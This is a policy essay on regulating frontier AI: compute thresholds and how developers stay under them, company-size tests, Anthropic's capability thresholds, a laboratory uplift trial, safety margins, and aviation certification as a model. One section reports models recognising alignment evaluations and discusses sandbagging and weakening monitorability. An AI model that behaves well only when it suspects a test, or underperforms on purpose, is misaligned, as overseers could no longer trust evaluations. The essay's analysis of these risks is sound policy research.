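Better algorithms are the most basic problem, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms rather than additional compute. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules.

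Outsiders cannot check this, because the leading companies keep their compute figures secret, and Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient. But McCandlish conceded that the lower threshold Anthropic now favours would probably affect the company more than most other developers. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says the figures include post-training, though a reply to it notes that "most" allows for the very largest Claude models being above the threshold. Even so, the law seems to miss a good part of the frontier it was written to cover.

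Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Such improvements do not necessarily allow anyone with a few chips to build a frontier model. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, the capable models that fall below a compute threshold will mostly come from well-funded companies working just under it.

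Developers can also reuse what an earlier model has learned. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, usually a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can cut the necessary compute by up to a factor of ten. Neither Biden's order nor the AI Act made clear whether the first model's compute counts if that model was below the threshold. Model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a finished model and continues training, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a developer could get the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

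Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold by using more compute after training, letting the model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as well. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less compute in training. Every answer needs that extra compute, which is a large expense for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps not for an attacker who needs one good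 answer.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the first, largest stage of training and to ignore fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised data. They reasoned that fine-tuning normally used about 1% as much compute as the first stage, and at most about 14% in any general-purpose model they knew of. That advice is now outdated. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of total compute and would take more as companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage. Their capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

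The AI Act's recitals and California's SB 53 both count the later stages of training towards the compute total. That closes the most obvious gap, but a stage that adds a lot of ability for little compute will barely change the total.

A company can stay under a compute threshold by splitting up its training or reporting it selectively, sometimes without lying. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legal definition of training compute would have to settle. Does it include the computing that produced artificial training data? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? If a model above the threshold invents a training method that keeps the next model below it, should the law cover the second model too? A company near the threshold will prefer the answers that keep it under. Two states with the same threshold could also answer differently and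 reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Outright concealment is harder to deal with. The EU's Joint Research Centre, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how hard it is to verify both the training runs that companies declare and those they don't. Cloud providers could help, as Heim and Koessler suggest, but a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider for the regulator to ask.

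### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission do this without new legislation and requires it to do so when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

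Setting the compute threshold is difficult partly because it could reasonably move either way. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, or raise it because those algorithms and cheaper chips bring more small developers over it. Heim and Koessler add that the right level also depends on conditions outside the model. If hospitals and banks become better at fending off attacks, a model of the same ability poses less risk.

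A moving line would avoid the need for constant amendments. Legislators could, for instance, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a line would catch about 14 to 16 models each year, a fairly stable number that a regulator could plan for. But today the line would be at about 9.4 × 10^25, close to the American one, and it would miss many of the same efficient models. It would also rise whenever one company trained a far larger model, even though the models that dropped below it would be no safer than before.

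Legislators can also combine compute with other measures, and coverage then depends on whether a model must meet one criterion or all of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows this with two versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train *or* used enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, so it would have covered new models that were more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This avoided covering cheap models, but it gave up the earlier version's protection against missing dangerous models as algorithms improved.

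The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert working group published at Newsom's request in June 2025, also favoured combinations. The group judged compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but thought that for most purposes it worked best alongside other measures. The group was sceptical of generic company-size thresholds.

Researchers have also proposed a more refined measure, effective compute, which adjusts raw training compute for improvements in algorithms. A model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice as much compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now. There is no agreed performance test for making the adjustment, and an outside body would need to see the company's methods to check the result.

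Pistillo and Villalobos would instead keep the raw total and write rules against evasion. Fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. Regulators would treat a distilled model as having used up to ten times its own compute, so one trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 5 × 10^25 and come under the EU's rules. They would make a similar correction for expanded models and also take run-time compute into account.

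These clauses would make deliberate evasion harder, but they lose some of the advantages of a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A company could dispute any multiplier between one and ten. Run-time compute is even harder to measure because it depends on how customers use the model after release, so a regulator would have to guess at it in advance.

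### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law should apply to any company that does enough frontier AI research, and that it is a mistake to start from the model. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, written before Ball joined the White House science office, includes sample wording that covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration. Research counts only if it aims at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker with a large budget for self-driving software would presumably not be covered.

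Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks and argue that AI companies are more like banks. A drug takes years to develop and does not change once it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the list of models, and legislators can follow it without understanding how training works.

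Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have one model that can act very capably on its own and another, weaker model that knows dangerous biology, and the danger might come from using them together. A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models can cover all these cases. It also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals and before any major change.

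One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat firms under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. With only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, this would also be hard to hide. California's law already includes affiliates' revenue when applying its $500 million test.

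Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say about small developers with dangerous models. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would put more money into society's defences instead.

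### Anthropic's combined test

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes using both training compute and company size. A developer would be covered if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

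Anthropic's compute line is a tenth of the one in the state laws, yet its test would exclude many developers whom the EU covers. The EU's line applies to everyone above it, whereas Anthropic's size conditions would exclude the small firms that France and Germany wanted to protect. That may explain why the two governments think 10^25 is too low while Anthropic recommends it. The size conditions would probably decide who is covered in most cases. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which is very little for a company with a billion-dollar research budget, so almost any company of that size that builds general-purpose models would cross the compute line.

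Two hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. The small one has a single, very efficient model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It earns $30 million a year and spends $150 million on research. The large one has a flagship model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a cheaper one trained with 6 × 10^25. It earns $6 billion from AI and spends $10 billion on research. The small developer's model and the large developer's cheaper model are equally good at breaking into computers.

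| Test | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Covered | Both models covered |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | Missed | Flagship covered, cheaper model missed |
| $1 billion in AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | Missed | Whole company covered |
| 10^25 FLOP and company size (Anthropic) | Missed | Covered, with both models |

The American threshold does worst here because it misses both of the models that are equally good at hacking. If the large developer had never trained its flagship, the threshold would miss that company altogether, despite its $6 billion in revenue. Judging from McCandlish's figures, such a case is plausible. Anthropic's test and the company test both fix that problem, and neither covers the small developer.

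Only the EU's threshold covers the small developer, and it does so narrowly. If better algorithms let the developer train the same model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would no longer be covered unless the Commission used its power to designate the model because of its abilities. The drawback of the EU's wider coverage is that it includes many other models above 10^25 FLOP, most of which are probably harmless by now.

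The gap matters less the further small developers are behind the frontier. If efficient methods mostly help large training runs, as Davidson suggests, a company with $150 million to spend will seldom match one with $10 billion, and a rule that covers the largest companies will cover most of the danger for now. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and says it may then make sense to add a capability threshold. But a small developer not covered by the law has no duty to run the tests that such a threshold depends on. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the threshold could even discourage testing, since a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model would bring itself under the rules.

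## Deciding how strict the rules are: testing for dangerous capabilities

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to look at first, but it is a poor guide to what developers should have to do. Most proposals base those requirements on dangerous-capability evaluations. AI companies have voluntarily set their own requirements this way since 2023, so regulators have some experience to learn from. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind and has rewritten it several times since, partly because its test results were so often inconclusive.

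### A biological-weapons example

The procedure starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. Suppose three science graduates with no experience of weapons want to make a known pathogen and release it. Without AI they would probably fail, because the laboratory work is difficult and they can't ask an expert for help. A good enough model could provide that help.

The developer then states the ability that would matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one fits this example. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The word "significantly" has to become something measurable. Suppose the developer decides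 that the danger level is a doubling of the group's chance of success. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.)

The cheapest tests are sets of written questions, which measure what a model knows about a subject such as virology. Planning exercises cost more because people have to write a plan with the model's help and experts have to grade it. Laboratory trials, in which people carry out the work, take months. In all of these tests, testers should switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse. An attacker might get around those safeguards with a jailbreak or steal the weights, so the developer needs to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

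The pass mark, the highest score a model can get without needing extra safeguards, should be below the danger level because tests are inaccurate and models gain abilities after release. Our developer might set it at 1.5 times the unaided chance of success. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how wide the buffer should be.

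Suppose the trial finds that the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.6. That is above the pass mark but below the danger level, so the developer applies the safeguards even though it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. At this level, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It exempts some trusted users, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and guards the weights against theft. The developer must also test the safeguards. Anthropic's standard requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.

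Finally, the developer has to repeat the tests as the model changes. Anthropic at first required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. It extended this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently but less thoroughly.

### Deriving the danger level from an acceptable risk

The most important number in the example, the doubling, was arbitrary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a better way to set it. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit.

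Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk is 20 ÷ 100,000, or 0.02%. Suppose also that the government will let AI add at most another 0.02 percentage points. If a model multiplies a group's chance of success by *f*, and safeguards keep a share *s* of the groups from getting its help, then

added risk = 0.02 points × (1 − *s*) × (*f* − 1).

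Without safeguards, the added risk reaches the limit when *f* is 2, so a doubling is the right danger level. With safeguards that stop 90% of the groups, *f* can rise to 11 before the added risk reaches the limit. Above 11, the developer must improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

Risk is the better measure in principle because, as the formula shows, it takes account of the safeguards and the number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, once it has a product to sell, that the risk is acceptable. It also lets a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. Other industries already set numerical risk limits. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a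 million, and aviation also has numerical targets.

The formula also shows why risk is so hard to estimate. If 200 groups are trying instead of 20, the danger level falls from a doubling to a 10% increase. Nobody knows how many groups there are, or how likely they are to succeed. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company judged on its own risk estimate has a reason to produce a low one. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety is worth paying for, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

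For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and mainly using capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. This still involves guesswork, but people can argue about the guesses before anyone knows how a particular model will score.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds are still mostly defined in words. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. The table's last column gives the company's most recent judgements relevant to them.

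| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Reached (September 2026) |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts needed to develop them | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk rated low (November 2026) |
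| Automated research | Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Met, judging by expected future models (November 2026) |

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns a different kind of attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model's help, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold covers only weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures the model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that a new model doesn't look safer merely because earlier models were already dangerous.

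OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley researchers Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) compared the versions the three companies had published by 2024. All three covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, and some also covered persuasion. Raman and colleagues found this list too narrow because it left out slower harms such as large-scale discrimination.

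Agreement on the list of dangers helps legislators, but it doesn't make the companies' results comparable. Anthropic itself warns that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. Two companies could use different tests, pass marks and definitions of "significantly", and both report that a model had stayed below the threshold for biological weapons. The state laws allow this because developers choose their own thresholds.

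### What Anthropic says went wrong

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its policy, along with an assessment of the first two and a half years. The assessment reported some successes. The company had built better classifiers because of the policy, and the safeguards for the lower weapons threshold, which it switched on in May 2025, had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

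Anthropic had expected that a model would visibly cross a capability threshold, and that the evidence would then persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not convincing evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are already available.

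When in doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards. A cautious company should do that, but uncertainty is a weak argument to put to a competitor or a legislature. The company also complained that governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

Anthropic's other problem was that it might be unable to meet its own requirements for more capable models. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. Reaching RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

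Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose and weakened its promise instead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. In return, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself.

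*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy. That is a good reason not to treat a voluntary policy as a substitute for law.

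The thresholds kept changing after February. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the one for novel weapons to track the threat more closely. In April and again in July it revised the one for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes reflect learning, but when a company changes a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or the threshold has become inconvenient. A change in May 2025 looks worse. In the same month that the safeguards for the lower weapons threshold first applied, the company narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this particular risk, which would come mainly from large numbers of users with a jailbreak.

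### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

Most evidence about biological risk comes from written tests, on which leading models already outscore experts. The best public evidence on whether models also provide practical help in the laboratory is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

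The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders, though none of them had authority over the design.

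The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The smaller results were more favorable to AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

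So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A doubling was the danger level in the invented example above, and it falls within the range from this trial. The developer therefore couldn't have told from this trial, the largest of its kind, whether its model was above or below that level.

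The results are also weak evidence about later models. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, which became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available in the last week. Both were more than a year old when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might do better, as might models connected to laboratory software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

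Some of the conditions made the tasks easier than they would be in real life, so the results could err in either direction. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

The trial suggests that high scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner, who may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. It also suggests that expert judgement can be badly off. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Any estimate of the risk from AI has to rely on judgements like these, at least until someone runs a trial.

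We can learn little from this about Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, which concerns trained scientists. They can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help them far more than it helped the novices.

### The November judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for approved organisations. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that the previous version had passed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". In November, the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not passed the higher threshold either.

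The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic asked people to work with the model on stand-in research problems, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one on rare earths. Each of these two had 16 participants, and 13 of those on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of those on the rare earths problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

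The quality of the work was much less alarming than those figures. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is very good at searching the literature and running analyses, but bad at judging which ideas matter. Since the higher threshold is about replacing a world-class expert, whose main contribution is that kind of judgement, the conclusion seems reasonable.

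Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts the method. He wants to know what score *would* have counted as crossing the threshold. Each new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the score is not yet high enough. He expects that one day someone will find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

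Anthropic deliberately leaves out a pass mark. Since October 2024 it has preferred to make an overall case that a model is far enough from a threshold, because tests fixed in advance may overlook new dangers or set off false alarms. This reasoning has some merit, since the tests quickly become outdated. But the approach gives up the main advantage of a threshold, which is that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether a model has crossed it. A regulator using this approach would have to trust the company's judgement or make its own.

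The threshold for automated research leaves much room for judgement. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. On 9 November it said that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold as a company, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Mowshowitz dismisses the first, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. This is another measurement very close to a threshold, but it doesn't settle the matter, because research effort and the pace of progress are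 different things.

### Models that suspect a test

So far the tests have been inaccurate for ordinary reasons, such as small samples and poor proxies. Another problem is that newer models can often distinguish a test from real use. Test scenarios tend to look artificial, and the models' training data, which covers much of the internet, includes a good deal about how people test AI.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves, for example whether it will sabotage a task or deceive its user when it has the chance. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do in real use.

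The model was right to suspect a test in these cases, but that doesn't prove it changed its behaviour. To interpret the 96%, one would also want to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that could reliably tell tests from ordinary work would be much more worrying than one that suspected a test everywhere, since the latter would have no reason to behave well only during tests.

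Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness, which is that a model may deliberately do badly on them. Researchers call this sandbagging. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this on biology tests, and the steady rise in its scores gives no obvious sign of it. But developers can't assume that a model is trying its best. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

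One answer is to watch the model's reasoning and actions while it works, usually with the help of another AI. The AI Security Institute reports that this is getting harder too, because several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### What wide safety margins buy, and what they cost

Supporters of thresholds have a good reply to much of this. A test doesn't have to be accurate if the pass mark is low enough, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off. Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with enough margin for errors in estimating the risk. Anthropic did roughly this with the lower weapons threshold when it applied the safeguards before it was sure they were necessary.

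Strict safeguards mainly inconvenience harmless users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that the company had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the rate was 5% and one session in 100,000 came from a would-be attacker (an invented figure). Out of 100,000 sessions, the safeguards would trigger in 5,000, and at least 4,999 of those would belong to people who meant no harm. Anthropic sent the blocked requests to a weaker model, so most of these users got a worse answer instead of no answer.

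For some users that is a serious loss. Medical researchers often ask about pathogens, and vaccine developers often need answers to the same questions that worry safety teams. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the company was right that it could do this safely, most of the original blocks had added very little safety. It then chose a wider safety margin again for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless work.

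A company can adjust a margin like this within weeks, so it would be better for the law to require a margin and let an agency set its size. Giving vetted researchers a less restricted version of the model also reduces how much the restrictions hinder legitimate research, though a small laboratory may find it harder to get approved than a large drug company.

Margins can't compensate for every kind of error. A pass mark set at half the danger level protects against a test that understates a model's ability by a third, but not against a model that hides most of what it can do or a threat that nobody thought to test for. Widening the margin enough to cover those cases would mean treating nearly every frontier model as dangerous, which would leave little point in testing.

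The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what crossing the pass mark triggers. Crossing the lower weapons threshold triggers classifiers and better security, which Anthropic could manage, so an early false alarm is tolerable. For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. If a developer can't build those, a wide margin means holding back a useful model that may turn out to be harmless.

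Anthropic recently accepted a disadvantage of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to the company's own policy, when careful developers pause alone, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace. A legal threshold could impose the same pause on every developer it covers, but a mistaken test would then delay them all.

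## How aviation safety regulation works

People who want governments to license frontier models often cite commercial aviation as the example to follow. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed licensing proposal, bases its steps on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies aircraft. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, in a country with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended on 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, but regulators have worked on it for a century and learned much of what they know from crashes.

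### Airlines asked for regulation, twice

In 1922 about 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying in the United States, and neither the aircraft nor their pilots needed a federal licence. Established companies operated half of the aircraft and had 12 accidents that year. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old military aircraft for a few hundred dollars and sold rides wherever they could, had 122 accidents. TIME's *Aeronautics* took these figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade body that was asking Congress to act. The figures don't account for hours flown, so gypsy pilots may not have been ten times as dangerous. Established companies still had a good reason to want rules, because a gypsy pilot's crash could frighten passengers away from airlines too.

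Many aviation leaders thought the public would not trust flying without federal regulation, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Their opponents distrusted government interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. The industry won, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. William MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped write the act, then ran the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch. He issued the first regulations on 31 December, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. They required licences for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce, but anyone who applied on time could carry on as before until July 1927. The first type certificate went to a three-seat open biplane.

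The second big law followed a series of midair collisions. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in uncongested airspace, killing all 128 people on board. FAA (2022), the agency's own chronology, counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and controllers had no way to separate aircraft flying by sight from those flying on instruments.

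In May 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, warned of "a crisis in the making" and proposed an independent aviation agency. The airlines' trade association backed the idea that November. Congress had still not created the agency when military jets hit two airliners in April and May 1958, killing 61 people in all. A senator introduced the bill the day after the second collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later. *Air Law*, a contemporary note in the *Michigan Law Review*, says it took these tragedies to make Congress act, but Congress could act so quickly because Curtis had already done the planning.

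Both times, the industry asked for rules that would also restrict others, namely the gypsy pilots in 1926 and the armed forces in 1958. This makes its support less surprising but doesn't make the rules any worse.

Some early rules failed. In 1941 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a simple flight recorder on certain airliners, but it dropped the requirement in 1944 because wartime shortages made the devices impossible to maintain. It tried again in 1947, but withdrew the rule the day before it was due to take effect because nobody could supply a reliable recorder. A third rule, made in 1957, lasted. The two failures did little harm because the board could repeal its own rules without waiting for Congress.

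### From application to first passenger

A company that wants to sell a new 180-seat jet briefs the FAA on the design and applies for a type certificate and a production certificate, which approves the factory. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the rest of the process into phases, each with separate duties for the company and the agency.

They start by settling the certification basis, the list of rules that this design must meet. Most of the rules already exist. If the jet has a feature that nobody foresaw, the FAA can write a special condition. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a different solution that is equally safe.

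The company then drafts certification plans, which set out how it will show that it meets each rule. The means of compliance might be a flight test, a calculation, an inspection or a simulation. The FAA has to find the method sound and agree on the criteria for accepting the result before the company produces the evidence.

FAA inspectors then check that each prototype matches the drawings, since a test flight in an aircraft built differently would prove little about the design. The company runs its own ground and flight tests and fixes the problems it finds. The FAA then authorises and oversees the official test flights. The company bears the burden of proof throughout. FAA regulations require it to show that it complies with every applicable rule and to sign a statement certifying that it has done so.

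If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. *Airworthiness*, a textbook on certification, stresses that this does not authorise anybody to operate an aircraft. The company also needs a production certificate for its factory, which requires showing that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, confirming that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition to fly. The airline and its pilots need separate approvals.

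Other countries have similar systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and national authorities apply them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European designs. It has aligned many of its requirements with the FAA's, and each agency relies on much of the other's work when it approves a foreign aircraft.

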